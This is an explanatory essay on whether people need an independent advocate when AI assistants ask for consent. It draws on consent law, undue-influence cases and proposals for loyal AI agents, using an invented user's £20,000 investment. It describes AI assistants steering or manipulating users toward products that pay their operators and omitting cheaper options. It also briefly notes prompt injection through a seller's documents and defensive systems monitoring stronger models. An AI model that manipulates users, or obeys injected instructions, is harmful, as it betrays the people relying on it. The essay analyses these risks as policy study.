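# Should people have an independent advocate when an AI system seeks their consent?

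## How AI systems ask for consent and what an independent advocate would do

An AI assistant is software that carries out tasks a person gives it in ordinary language. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an agent that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Some of those actions cost money, expose private information or commit the user to a contract. Before taking such an action, the assistant usually stops and asks the user for permission in a message called a permission prompt.

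Should a user's "yes" count, at least when much is at stake, if only the assistant has advised her? Courts have faced the same problem with human advisers, and have long been willing to undo certain gifts, guarantees and mortgages when the person who signed had no independent legal advice, meaning advice from a lawyer who acts for that person and not for the party seeking consent. An independent advocate would do a similar job for the user of an AI system. The advocate is a human or AI adviser who serves only the user and is separate from both the assistant that makes the request (the requesting assistant) and the company that runs that assistant and may profit from the user's agreement (the operator).

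### What assistants ask people to approve

The most visible requests for consent are those an AI agent makes before a single action. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that when Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain in November 2026, the company said users would have to approve each purchase, even if they had already connected the store and saved a payment method. OpenAI's Dots agents ask for approval at similar points. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

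Standing permissions last longer than one-time permissions and are easier to forget. A Muse user can tell the agent to keep looking for a gift, and the instruction stays in effect after the chat ends. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords, so a user who says yes once may be permitting many later sign-ins.

Requests for data overlap with both. According to GeekRadar, Muse treats reading a user's email and sending email as separate permissions. Before the launch, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* that the agent would also track spending in users' bank accounts. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which is also Britain's consumer regulator, wants firms to explain clearly the consequences of giving an agent more access or autonomy. Meta changed Muse's terms after talks with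 the CMA, but Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the regulator did not say which clauses changed.

Consent is also needed for contracts with third parties such as shops, airlines and insurers. An AI system has no legal personality in European law, so when an agent clicks "I agree", someone else must be agreeing. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, argues that it is always a person. The click binds the user if the agent acted within the authority she gave it, but generally not if the agent exceeded it. The EU's planned digital identity wallet could carry proof of that authority for merchants to check online, such as a certificate that the agent may spend up to €100 for a named user.

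Rida also sorts delegation into four levels. At the first, the agent fills the basket and the user confirms. At the second, it handles routine matters, such as renewing a subscription, within limits the user has set. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs on the user's behalf under an authority that others can verify. At the fourth, it carries out a whole sequence of comparing, booking and paying across several services. As delegation rises, the user sees fewer prompts, and each one covers more. At the highest level, an adviser would have to reach the user when she grants the authority, because she may never see the individual purchases.

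### Maria's £20,000

Maria is an invented user in Britain. For two years an assistant has paid her bills, found her cheaper insurance and sorted her email, and she has mostly stopped checking its work. One evening the assistant shows her a permission prompt proposing to move £20,000 of her savings into an investment fund, with two sentences of reasons and a button to approve. The seller of the fund pays the assistant's operator for each customer who invests. Maria can refuse without penalty.

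A real operator could not simply do this and call itself a software company. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance, warned in November 2026 that firms may need its authorisation once their agents move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, whatever the firms call themselves. British rules have also barred financial advisers from taking commission on most retail investments since the end of 2012. If the prompt legally counted as a personal recommendation, the payment could be unlawful. The example assumes that the ban does not apply, perhaps because the prompt falls just short of that legal definition.

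### What makes consent valid

Lawyers and ethicists commonly look for three elements of valid consent. The person needs capacity, meaning she can understand the relevant facts, weigh them and communicate a decision. She needs adequate information about what she is agreeing to. And she has to agree voluntarily, without coercion or improper pressure.

Maria has the capacity to consent. Two sentences can hardly cover the fund's charges, the chance of loss and the payment to the operator, but a longer and more honest prompt could. It is harder to check whether her consent is voluntary, since even a well-informed person can say yes mainly because of who is asking.

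Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the organisation that relies on it must be able to prove it (National Law Review, *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows*). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data regulators, applied "freely given" to large platforms that make people either consent or pay. The EDPB (2024) reasoned that consent is not free if the fee is high enough to effectively inhibit choice. It is also unlikely to be free if people who decline both options lose a service that matters for their social life or work, especially where lock-in makes leaving difficult. The organisation that asks for consent must also assess, case by case, whether there is an imbalance of power.

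That reasoning fits some requests from assistants closely. A user whose assistant has accumulated years of her preferences may be unable to take them to a competitor, and may be left with a much poorer service if she declines to share her inbox. The reasoning fits Maria's transfer badly, because the GDPR covers her data and not her savings. She would also lose nothing by refusing, so she would not meet the test of detriment. The Board's general guidelines are closer to her situation, because under them consent is also invalid when inappropriate influence keeps a person from exercising her free will.

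Rida notes that European courts set aside consent to a contract for mistake, fraud or duress, and that abuse of a person's dependency is one form of duress. A faulty recommendation might cause a mistake, and an interface that pushes the user to click might amount to fraud. Dependency could arise where people can hardly reach a service without the assistant.

### Why the requesting assistant's position is unusual

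People are used to taking advice from someone with an interest in their decision, but an AI assistant that asks for consent can combine kinds of influence that are separate in more familiar cases. A car salesman frames the offer and gains from the sale, but the buyer knows he is selling, and he has not read her email. An accountant may have seen all of a client's bank statements, but owes her professional duties. A husband who wants his wife to guarantee his business loan knows her intimately and benefits if she signs, but the bank writes the form. Maria's assistant draws on a detailed record of her finances and habits, selects the options she sees, words the prompt and advises her, and its operator earns money if she agrees.

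In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA describes the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". Persistent personalisation could make it harder for consumers to see when an agent is steering them, and they could end up with products that suit them less and earn more for somebody else. The CMA also warns that people who delegate for long enough may lose the ability to notice errors. Gabriel and colleagues similarly argue that the natural conversation and close personalisation that make an assistant helpful also expose its user to inappropriate influence.

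Both works offer judgments about risk, not measurements. In March 2026, the CMA still described most agents that consumers encountered as narrow and cautious. That description was soon outdated, because by October Muse had gained over 10 million users across the United States and Canada, according to Meta figures cited by Radar Digital.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, sets a standard for human oversight that Maria's button does not meet. Whoever oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow when something looks wrong. Maria has power and authority because she can press "no", but she lacks access. She cannot see which funds the assistant passed over, or whether the seller's payment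 influenced the choice. The paper adds that an agent may present a confident narrative that encourages automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output.

Not every assistant has this conflict. An operator funded only by subscriptions gains nothing from Maria's answer, and a system with two years of her accounts may well give her better advice than a stranger with twenty minutes. It is unusual for a system to have that knowledge while its operator has a stake in her answer.

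### Undue influence, with two parties or three

Undue influence is the legal ground for undoing a transaction that a person entered because someone else had an improper hold over their will. *For Richer For Poorer Until Debt Do Us Part*, a 2001 note by the law firm Reynolds Porter Chamberlain, traces it to the courts of equity, the English courts that gave remedies where the common law had none. Undue influence occurs when someone uses another person's trust or dependence to obtain their agreement, even without threats or lies. For example, a widow who leaves all money matters to her nephew may calmly sign her house over to him, knowing exactly what the deed does. A court may still set the gift aside if his hold over her explains it.

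It is uncertain whether the doctrine of undue influence would apply to Maria. The prominent cases that *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) lists, from *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* in the 1990s to *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* in 2025, arose from bank lending and influence between people. An AI system is not a legal person, so a court would presumably have to treat its influence over Maria as the operator's.

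It also matters who made the deal. The operator influences Maria through the assistant, but another company sells her the fund, so hers is a three-party case. It would be a two-party case if the operator were selling its own fund. In the classic three-party dispute, a husband presses his wife to become the guarantor (also called a surety) of his loan, which means she promises to pay his debt, often with a home as security. The bank, which has put no pressure on her, wants to enforce the guarantee. The leading decision is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001).

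A bank in that position can say that it did nothing wrong, so the dispute is about what it knew or should have suspected, and what it did about it. The fund seller in Maria's case would find it harder to defend itself this way, because it pays the operator for every customer who says yes. If a court decided that the operator was acting for the seller, the case would be much like a two-party one.

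### Understanding and emancipation

An adviser can aim to help people understand a decision or, more ambitiously, to help them judge it for themselves. Suppose the adviser spends twenty minutes with Maria explaining the charges, the chance of loss, how long a withdrawal takes and who pays whom. She repeats it all back correctly, so she understands what the transaction does and what its risks are. Then she approves the transfer anyway, because the assistant has been right for two years and she would feel foolish overruling it.

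The greater aim is emancipation, meaning that Maria decides free of the other party's influence, and the advice has failed to achieve it. An adviser trying to achieve it would have to ask what Maria had wanted the money for before the prompt appeared, show her options that the assistant left out, and perhaps suggest that she wait a week. She might still buy the fund. Emancipation concerns how she reaches her decision, so it is much harder to check than whether she can recite the charges.

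English courts have required less of a solicitor who advises a wife about a guarantee. According to a note on *Etridge* in Estates Gazette, a property magazine, the solicitor must try to make sure that she understands the nature and effect of the transaction, but need not satisfy himself that there is no undue influence unless special facts alert him. Under the same rule for AI systems, an advocate would have to try to make sure that the person understands what they are agreeing to, but would not usually have to check for undue influence.

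### Four designs

An independent advocate for Maria would see the prompt and the fund's terms, find out who profits, and advise her without the requesting assistant taking part. The decision would remain hers, so she could invest even if the advocate told her the fund was a poor choice.

The most traditional design is a human adviser, such as a lawyer or financial planner, whom Maria has to consult before the money moves. The adviser has professional duties and can be sued, but also charges a fee and takes time, which may be tolerable for £20,000 but is unreasonable for a pair of shoes. A compulsory rule therefore needs a trigger, a fact about the transaction that makes advice compulsory, which might be the sum or a payment from the seller to the operator. Such a rule can also cause deterrence, meaning that it changes what people offer or choose before they consult any adviser. An operator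 that knows an outsider will examine the fund may never propose it, and Maria may avoid a product that requires an appointment.

A separate AI agent could do the job in seconds and for very little money, so the threshold for using one could be much lower. The difficulty is making sure it is separate. A second agent from the same operator doesn't meet the definition. An agent from another company might still run on the same underlying model, or the company might take money from a rival fund. The agent would also need to know a lot about Maria to be useful, which means another request for her data.

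Under the third design, the prompt links to an outside adviser, human or AI, and Maria can choose whether to get a second opinion. This design interrupts her evening the least, but it relies on her to suspect that she needs help. A person who has stopped checking her assistant's work may not suspect that.

The fourth design replaces the advocate with a legal duty of loyalty on the assistant, in practice on its operator, to put the user's interests before its own or anyone else's. British law already imposes weaker duties. The CMA says in *Agentic AI and consumers* that businesses may not mislead, manipulate or exert undue pressure on consumers, whether through staff or software. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's expectations for agents extend to its Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes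 for retail customers. Neither rule requires the operator to put Maria's interests first, as a duty of loyalty would. Under that duty, the operator would have to justify taking any money from the seller.

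## Arguments for and against requiring an advocate

Writers disagree about how to remedy disloyal AI assistants. Some would give the user an agent of her own. Others would hold the operator responsible for the loyalty of the assistant she already has. A more sceptical group of lawyers doubts that her consent can count for much, whoever advises her, and would rather restrict what companies may do even when she consents. None of them proposes a rule quite like the courts' rule on independent legal advice, but their arguments are relevant to such a rule, and some count against it.

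### An agent that works for the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish intermediaries who represent one side, such as lawyers, from those who go between two, such as matchmakers. They describe large online platforms as self-interested go-betweens because the platforms set the terms on which buyers and sellers meet and take a cut. A platform agent, their term for an AI agent controlled by such a company, would play the same role with better tools. Targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns across billions of people and usually has little effect on any one of them, but an agent with years of a user's messages and purchases could tailor its pitch to her alone. It could also make it harder for her to switch to a rival.

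Kapoor and colleagues instead propose an "agent advocate", which the user controls and which has no competing obligations to a platform. It could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see what it does with their data. Maria, the invented user whose assistant seeks her consent to move £20,000 of her savings into a fund, would then have an advocate as her everyday assistant, and no seller would be paying its maker. This goes further than adding a second adviser, because it would replace the conflicted assistant.

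They do not expect the market to do this on its own. They ask governments to provide computing power and capable AI models that no platform owns, to support open standards that let agents from different makers deal with each other, and to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. They also concede that platform agents may be more convenient, and that hundreds of millions of people already use platforms' chatbots even though alternatives exist. That concession supports requiring an advocate more than they acknowledge, because if most people won't choose an advocate when one is available, a voluntary scheme will miss most of those who need one.

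*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes a lighter alternative called "defensive systems". These would be AI models that read what another AI system tells a person, judge whether it is misleading, and add missing context. To define what counts as misleading, Tarsney imagines the person in "semi-ideal conditions", where she has all the relevant public information and enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her towards a choice that she would consider, under those conditions, worse than the one she would otherwise have made. Applying this definition doesn't require judging what the AI system intends or what is objectively good for her.

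Researchers could in principle test Maria's prompt this way by recording what people choose without it, what they choose after reading it, and what they endorse after studying the fund at length with good information. Tarsney thinks this is far too laborious to do for every model, since each would take thousands of hours of human work. Researchers could instead use a smaller set of careful human judgments to train the defensive systems. But the definition tests for understanding more than for emancipation, since people who habitually defer may still do so when they have information and time.

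Regulators could run the defensive systems and fund them by taxing the operators they oversee, companies could adopt them as an industry norm, or a non-profit could offer one as a browser plug-in. The version run by regulators comes closest to a compulsory advocate, because the law would require AI content to carry an assessment even if the reader hadn't asked for one. Tarsney would accept that only with very strong assurance that the systems' training was politically neutral.

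Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes an agent for more everyday requests, such as cookie banners. It would learn a user's attitude to privacy from a short self-assessment, read each site's policy and answer routine requests itself. For example, it would accept analytics cookies on news sites for a user who doesn't mind them, and refuse third-party tracking for a user who objects to it. If it couldn't interpret a policy with confidence, or the risk was high, it would explain what was uncertain and leave the decision to the user. The user could also review the agent's reasons afterwards and override it. If even the minimum consent looked too risky, the agent would suggest another service.

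Freiberger reports no trial of this design. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, had already doubted that such choices could be automated well. Earlier attempts, including the "Do Not Track" browser setting, failed, and Solove argues that a sensible decision about data depends too much on context. This objection has lost some of its force, because those attempts used fixed signals, whereas a language model can read the particular policy. But an agent can still learn little from a short questionnaire about how a user would weigh an unfamiliar risk against a benefit she wants. Freiberger also accepts that, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and freely given, the agent can only support the user's decisions and cannot legally stand in for her, which is hard to reconcile with software that clicks "accept" by itself.

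An advocate could help Maria most by screening every request with little effort and interrupting her only for the few that matter.

### Loyalty inside the assistant

Requiring an advocate adds someone to watch the operator's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Forbidding the conflict would be more direct. The law already forbids such conflicts for fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who owe someone a duty of loyalty.

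Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that AI systems fit fiduciary law better than earlier technology did. The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries". Marks thinks their idea never took hold because platforms had no defined purpose, received no meaningful delegation from users and did not invite the kind of trust that makes a person vulnerable. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and these systems cultivate all three features. Whether a fiduciary duty arises would depend on how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it.

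Under this approach, an assistant can create a duty by the way it talks, but the company that deploys the assistant bears that duty. Loyalty would rule out kickbacks, self-dealing and the exploitation of emotional reliance, and the company could not use its terms of service to escape the duty. Maria's operator would struggle to defend itself in court, because its assistant spent two years earning her trust and then recommended a fund whose seller was paying the operator.

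Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases a similar standard on how conversational agents are designed. Erickson argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it builds a system to seem attentive and competent, like a human adviser. The agent would have to disclose a conflict of interest, or decline to advise if the conflict is serious enough. For example, if a user asked about small-business loans and the platform had taken money from payday lenders, the agent would have to tell her. Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by placing the duty on the companies that design and deploy it.

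The best argument for this approach is that a duty of loyalty covers small purchases as well as large ones, from a £40 pair of shoes to a £20,000 investment. It also applies while the assistant is still choosing which funds to mention, whereas an advocate usually gets involved when the only choice left is yes or no. The duty also requires no appointment, and Maria doesn't have to show her accounts to a second company.

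Supporters of this duty disagree about how to create it. Marks thinks courts can recognise it now, using the same case-by-case inquiry they have long applied to new relationships. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) think the common law is unlikely to recognise it, because agency requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want a statute, starting with sectors such as finance and healthcare. It would make developers and deployers disclose commercial relationships, forbid them to steer users against the users' own interests, and restrict the use of data to the task. It would also require them to get the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions. Even a loyal assistant would therefore have to ask Maria for consent to those actions, and somebody would still have to advise her on whether to give it.

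Genasci Smith and colleagues admit that enforcement is the weak point. A user who never sees the cheaper alternative doesn't know she has anything to complain about, and her loss is often too small to justify a lawsuit.

A third route is contract. The American organisation Consumer Reports is working with Stanford to build agents that are "loyal by design". According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, the plans include an open rating service for agents and a way to delegate authority to them and revoke it later. Software cannot owe legal duties on its own, so Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* pairs the AI agent with a trusted organisation that operates it.

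In *Loyal Agent Evals*, written for the same initiative, Greenwood (2026) recommends that operators promise specific behaviour, such as disclosing any seller's payment that influences a recommendation. In April 2026 Greenwood checked the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none expressly accepted such duties. Consumer Reports' own user agreement disclaims any fiduciary relationship with its users. But firms that sell software to lawyers often accept a limited role as the lawyer's agent, because their customers could otherwise endanger the confidentiality of client communications. The refusal to accept such duties elsewhere therefore looks like a commercial choice. Researchers have begun to test whether models behave as such promises require.

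*AI Agents are not ready* raises a harder objection. Trainers, hosts, developers and toolmakers all shape what a model does, so there may be no single party that can ensure its loyalty. A law can name who must pay, but that doesn't make the model act loyally. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) reply that a company that can't ensure its agent's good faith has a reason not to deploy it. They also quote Walmart's chief executive telling investors that shoppers who used its assistant Sparky spent about 35% more than those who did not. People planning a big shop may be more likely to open Sparky, so the figure doesn't prove that it caused the extra spending, but it does suggest why a retailer might resist a duty of loyalty.

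The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would use both remedies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would let people appoint an outside agent to act for them on large platforms. The agent's provider would owe duties that the user could not waive, including one against self-dealing. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, found a matching duty for the platforms' own assistants in the earlier draft, so that Amazon would have to make Alexa serve the shopper. The bill went to a Senate committee. It would give Maria a right to choose a different agent but would not require her to consult one.

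### Limits on what may be asked

Even if the prompt told Maria plainly that the fund's seller pays the operator, it would probably not help her much. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) explain why in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. Compulsory disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies convey them properly, and people read, understand and use them, and at least one of these steps usually fails. Full notices overwhelm readers, short ones mislead them, and each notice competes with all the others they receive. Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

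Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that people facing a hard decision generally look for advice and have little interest in data, which seems to favour an advocate. They add that the adviser must truly be expert and on the client's side, which is difficult to guarantee.

Another part of their critique counts against requiring an advocate. American courts can strike an oppressive term from a contract partly because the company hid it. If the company handed over the correct form and the customer signed it, the customer loses that argument and the term may survive. A certificate of independent advice could protect a bad fund in the same way, because the operator would point out that Maria had her own adviser and a court might not inquire further.

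In their later essay *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to work out which problems need meaningful regulation and what kind would help. In Maria's case, an obvious option is to ban the seller's payment. That would remove the operator's reason to steer her, much as Britain's ban on commission did for most retail investment advice.

Solove makes a related argument that most consent to the use of personal data lacks what the philosopher Heidi Hurd called "moral magic", the power to turn a trespass into a dinner party, because people can't realistically understand what they are agreeing to. Attempts to make consent more rigorous can backfire. Cookie banners gave companies a documented "yes", which may have emboldened them to do more with the data, although people mostly clicked to make the banner go away.

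Solove would therefore treat consent as a weak licence. Even after a user clearly agreed, a company would have to be loyal to her, respect her reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risks. It would also have to seek her consent properly. Solove would still keep consent, because some people want to trade data for discounts and should be free to.

The argument is explicitly about privacy and applies less well to money, because Maria can learn more about one fund than about everything a company might infer from her inbox. It applies better to standing permissions. In 2012 Netflix persuaded Congress to let customers consent once to the sharing of their viewing history for up to two years. The law had previously required consent for each disclosure. People who agree in advance may not think of the particular video they would rather keep private. Similarly, a user who gives her assistant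 general authority to invest may not have thought of this fund.

Legal limits on what AI systems may request protect people who would ignore any advice, which advocates can't do. But banning a type of request also blocks the cases where accepting would be a good deal, and the regulator has to identify the type beforehand. Advocates make the most sense for requests that are lawful and often sensible to accept but can badly hurt some of the people who accept them.

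### Paternalism

Maria is a competent adult. A rule that makes her see an adviser before spending her own money implies that she can't be trusted with it, and may force her to show her finances to a stranger.

The usual reply is that the decision remains Maria's. Tarsney describes defensive systems as "minimal paternalism", because they answer misleading speech with more speech and ban very little. Erickson similarly argues that when a user asks for advice on vaping, a loyal agent can warn her of the risks and still answer. Both replies work well for a warning beside the prompt, but less well for a compulsory consultation, which would prevent Maria from investing tonight.

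A better defence is that the assistant may have too much influence over the person's decision. If Maria approves the transfer because she has stopped questioning the assistant, her "yes" may not be the independent choice that the objection seeks to protect. But this defence needs a limit, because, as Solove points out, people constantly decide with poor information, under biases and pressure, and a law that overrode every such decision would leave them almost no freedom. A duty to take advice is easier to justify when there is a definite sign of influence, such as long reliance on the assistant combined with a payment to the operator, than when a person is just in a hurry.

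If people could opt out of having an advocate, the assistant could recommend that they do so. A user who trusts the assistant would follow that recommendation, just as she would follow its recommendation to buy a fund. The law could reduce this problem by accepting a waiver only if she gives it to the advocate directly.

Goodman worries that even a faithful agent may weaken people's judgment or fix their tastes by shopping for them. Ordinary shopping exercises that judgment, since people balance price against quality or ethics and sometimes change their minds about what they want. An advocate that just told Maria "don't buy" could have the same effect, with her deferring to a new machine instead of the old one. An advocate that asked what she wanted the money for would leave more of the judgment to her.

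### A simple rule for costs and benefits

Advice costs money and time, and it sometimes talks people out of good deals. Consider a rule that makes advice compulsory for one type of transaction. Let p be the chance that the deal is bad, L the loss if it is, and q the chance that advice stops a bad deal. On average, advice then prevents a loss of p·q·L. Let c be the cost of the advice, including the user's time. The deal is good with probability 1 − p. Advice stops a good deal with probability f, and the user then misses its value, G. The requirement is worthwhile when

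p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

The following numbers are invented. Suppose one deal in ten is bad and would cost Maria £5,000, a quarter of what she would invest, while a good deal is worth £200 to her. Advice stops one bad deal in five and one good deal in twenty. The benefit of requiring advice is then 0.1 × 0.2 × £5,000, or £100 per person, and the good deals it stops cost 0.9 × 0.05 × £200, or £9. Adding the adviser's fee brings the total cost to £11 if an AI adviser charges £2, well below the benefit, but to £309 if a human adviser charges £300, well above it.

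The next table starts from these two cases and changes one number at a time.

| Case | Benefit | Cost | Worth requiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser at £2 | £100 | £11 | Yes |
| Human adviser at £300 | £100 | £309 | No |
| Human adviser, bad deal costs £20,000 | £400 | £309 | Yes |
| Human adviser, four deals in ten are bad | £400 | £306 | Yes |
| AI adviser, good deal worth £2,500 | £100 | £114.50 | No |
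| AI adviser, one deal in fifty is bad | £20 | £11.80 | Yes, narrowly |

A human adviser becomes worthwhile when the potential loss is large or when the rule targets deals that are especially likely to be bad. If four in ten of the deals in which a seller pays the operator were bad, a rule limited to deals with such payments could justify the £300 fee. A human might also stop more bad deals than the 20% assumed for both advisers, but with the original numbers he would have to stop about 62% to cover his fee.

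Cheap advice isn't always worth requiring either. When good deals are very valuable, an overcautious AI adviser can do harm that exceeds its £2 price. The final row covers a hypothetical case in which a duty of loyalty has already made bad deals rare. An advocate would still pass, but by only about £8, so the two remedies are partly substitutes.

Delay and fatigue both count toward c. Solove warns that people who face constant requests stop thinking about each one, and they would presumably also stop thinking about advice if it were compulsory for every purchase. Freiberger's screening agent and the high-stakes threshold in *Designing Loyalty* are both meant to save the user's attention for decisions where p or L is large.

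The rule leaves out deterrence, which researchers have studied in the mortgage market. If an outsider will examine their proposals, operators might stop offering bad funds, and they might stop offering good ones too. The benefit isn't counted in q, nor the harm in f. The rule also places no value on emancipation, so when Maria thinks the matter over with an adviser and freely decides to invest, the calculation counts only the fee.

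### Unequal access

Averages also hide who benefits. Losing £5,000 may annoy one user and ruin another, yet the rule counts both losses equally. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found that disclosure "helps most those who need help least", because educated and prosperous people are better placed to use it. Everyone else may even help pay for that advantage. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the cable company Comcast, which let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they wrote within 30 days. Few unsophisticated customers would know to do this, but Comcast could spread the cost of any resulting lawsuits over every customer's bill.

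Use of an optional advocate would probably follow the same pattern. A compulsory advocate would reach everybody, but a flat fee of £300 would take the largest share of income from the poorest people, and some would forgo substantial benefits to avoid paying it.

AI could make the fee for advice trivial, but the quality of the advice could still differ. Greenwood suggests that operators could sell "agency-grade" loyalty as a premium service. That might well speed the development of loyal agents, but users on free plans could be left with assistants funded by sellers. Kapoor and colleagues recommend public computing power and open models, which would help small companies and non-profits offer better alternatives.

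Tarsney's tax on operators would also help keep advisers independent if a regulator spends the proceeds. An adviser whom the operator chose and paid directly would have a reason to please the operator. With a tax, the operator pays but has no say in who advises Maria, although it may recover some of the money through higher prices.

### Who checks the advocate?

If Maria needs an advocate because she can't trust her assistant, she may need another adviser to tell her whether to trust the advocate. Kapoor and colleagues write that the problem of ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved", and that a company that starts out serving users may later find it more profitable to serve someone else. Freiberger likewise warns that commercial incentives could lead a guardian agent to serve sellers instead of its user. The agent also needs sensitive data about its user, which Freiberger would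 keep on the user's device.

The seller can also influence an AI advocate through the fund's documents, which the seller wrote and the advocate must read. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that language models sometimes fail to distinguish a user's instructions from outside content, so an instruction hidden in a document can redirect them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Some replies rely on institutions. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that identify an agent and the company accountable for it, and clearinghouses to monitor transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. Under the AI AGENT Act, providers would register with the US Federal Trade Commission, and those certified by an approved body would be presumed to comply. Kolt (2026), who analyses AI agents through the law of agency, doubts that conventional tools will be enough, because monitoring and enforcement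 may fail when agents make decisions that nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Goodman adds that an honest mistake about what a user wants can be hard to distinguish from self-dealing. A certified advocate that gives bad advice might therefore be treated as merely mistaken.

Tarsney argues instead that the checker has the easier job, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. A liar has to keep a story consistent and hope that the listener doesn't come across certain facts, while an honest adviser can point to them. Regulators could increase this advantage by giving the defensive system full information about the model it monitors and giving that model almost none about the defensive system. A weaker system might then be able to check a stronger one. Tarsney concedes that these advantages are not absolute, and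 that a dangerous system might need to deceive people only once or twice.

This argument is more convincing about lies than about omissions. Maria's assistant can mislead her just by leaving out cheaper funds, and then it has no false statements to keep consistent. An advocate could find those funds, but only by looking beyond the material the assistant provides.

An advocate that makes plenty of its own errors may still catch the assistant's if it has a different owner and a different underlying model, because the two are then less likely to fail on the same occasions. If both run on the same model, the advocate may accept the assistant's bad reasoning because it has the same flaws, and q could fall close to zero while Maria still pays c. Human advisers are constrained by licensing and the threat of lawsuits, though some have taken commission too. An AI advocate can do its work without Maria's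 passwords or any power to spend her money, so it could give her bad advice but could not move the £20,000.

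## Court decisions on whether advice freed a person from influence

Courts have been deciding for more than two centuries when a person's agreement counts as her own. The question usually arises after the fact, when someone who gave away property or signed a ruinous agreement asks a court to undo it and the other side replies that she had a lawyer. Courts require the most of the lawyer in two-party cases, and Maria's would be one if the operator sold the fund itself.

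### Proof and presumption

A claimant can prove undue influence directly, for example with evidence of threats or of pressure that wore her down. More often she relies on a presumption, which arises if she shows that she trusted or depended on the other party and that the transaction, such as a gift of nearly everything she owns, is not explained by ordinary motives like friendship or charity.

English and Australian courts presume influence in certain relationships, such as those between solicitor and client, doctor and patient, or religious adviser and follower. Marriage is not among them, according to Ohrenstein's *Undue Influence and Duress*, a barrister's guide to English law. In other relationships, claimants must prove trust or dependence from their own history with the other party. A very common example is the relationship between an elderly person and someone who manages their money.

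Once the claimant has shown both things, the other party must produce evidence that she acted of her own free will. The usual evidence is independent advice, but advice that only helps her understand the transaction may not be enough. Ohrenstein quotes Lord Hobhouse in *Etridge*: "It is their weakness which is being protected, not their inability to comprehend." Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports a similar ruling that a solicitor's involvement is not enough by itself. The court must be satisfied that the advice was relevant and effective enough to free the giver's judgment from influence.

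### What the adviser had to know and say

*Allcard v Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887, concerned Miss Allcard, a young woman with an inheritance who joined an Anglican sisterhood. According to Allen's *Allcard v Skinner* (2022), she took a vow of poverty, accepted a rule of obedience, and gave money and railway stock to the mother superior. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 to recover gifts of £10,171. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that, on the evidence at the trial, she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not legal advice.

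Her adviser was her brother, a practising barrister, and the trial judge thought his advice went a long way towards showing that she had acted freely. The Court of Appeal disagreed, largely because of when he gave it. He had advised her before some of the early gifts, but the appeal concerned stock that she transferred in 1874, when the rules of the sisterhood barred her from consulting outsiders without the mother superior's consent. Lord Justice Bowen said that the court should examine her condition when she made the gift. He said she needed a "full and free opportunity for counsel and advice outside", and the means to consider her worldly position, but he did not say what an adviser should have told her.

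The judges found that nobody had pressured Miss Allcard and that the mother superior had kept nothing for herself. The presumption of undue influence still applied, because it was meant to prevent abuse of such relationships and did not require a wrongful act. Miss Allcard lost, however, because she had waited six years after leaving the sisterhood to ask for her money back.

An Australian court later went further in *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna*, which Allen also describes. A follower of Hare Krishna gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a community, although they had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. The court still found undue influence despite this warning from the people who stood to benefit, and it relied heavily on how large and unwise the gift was.

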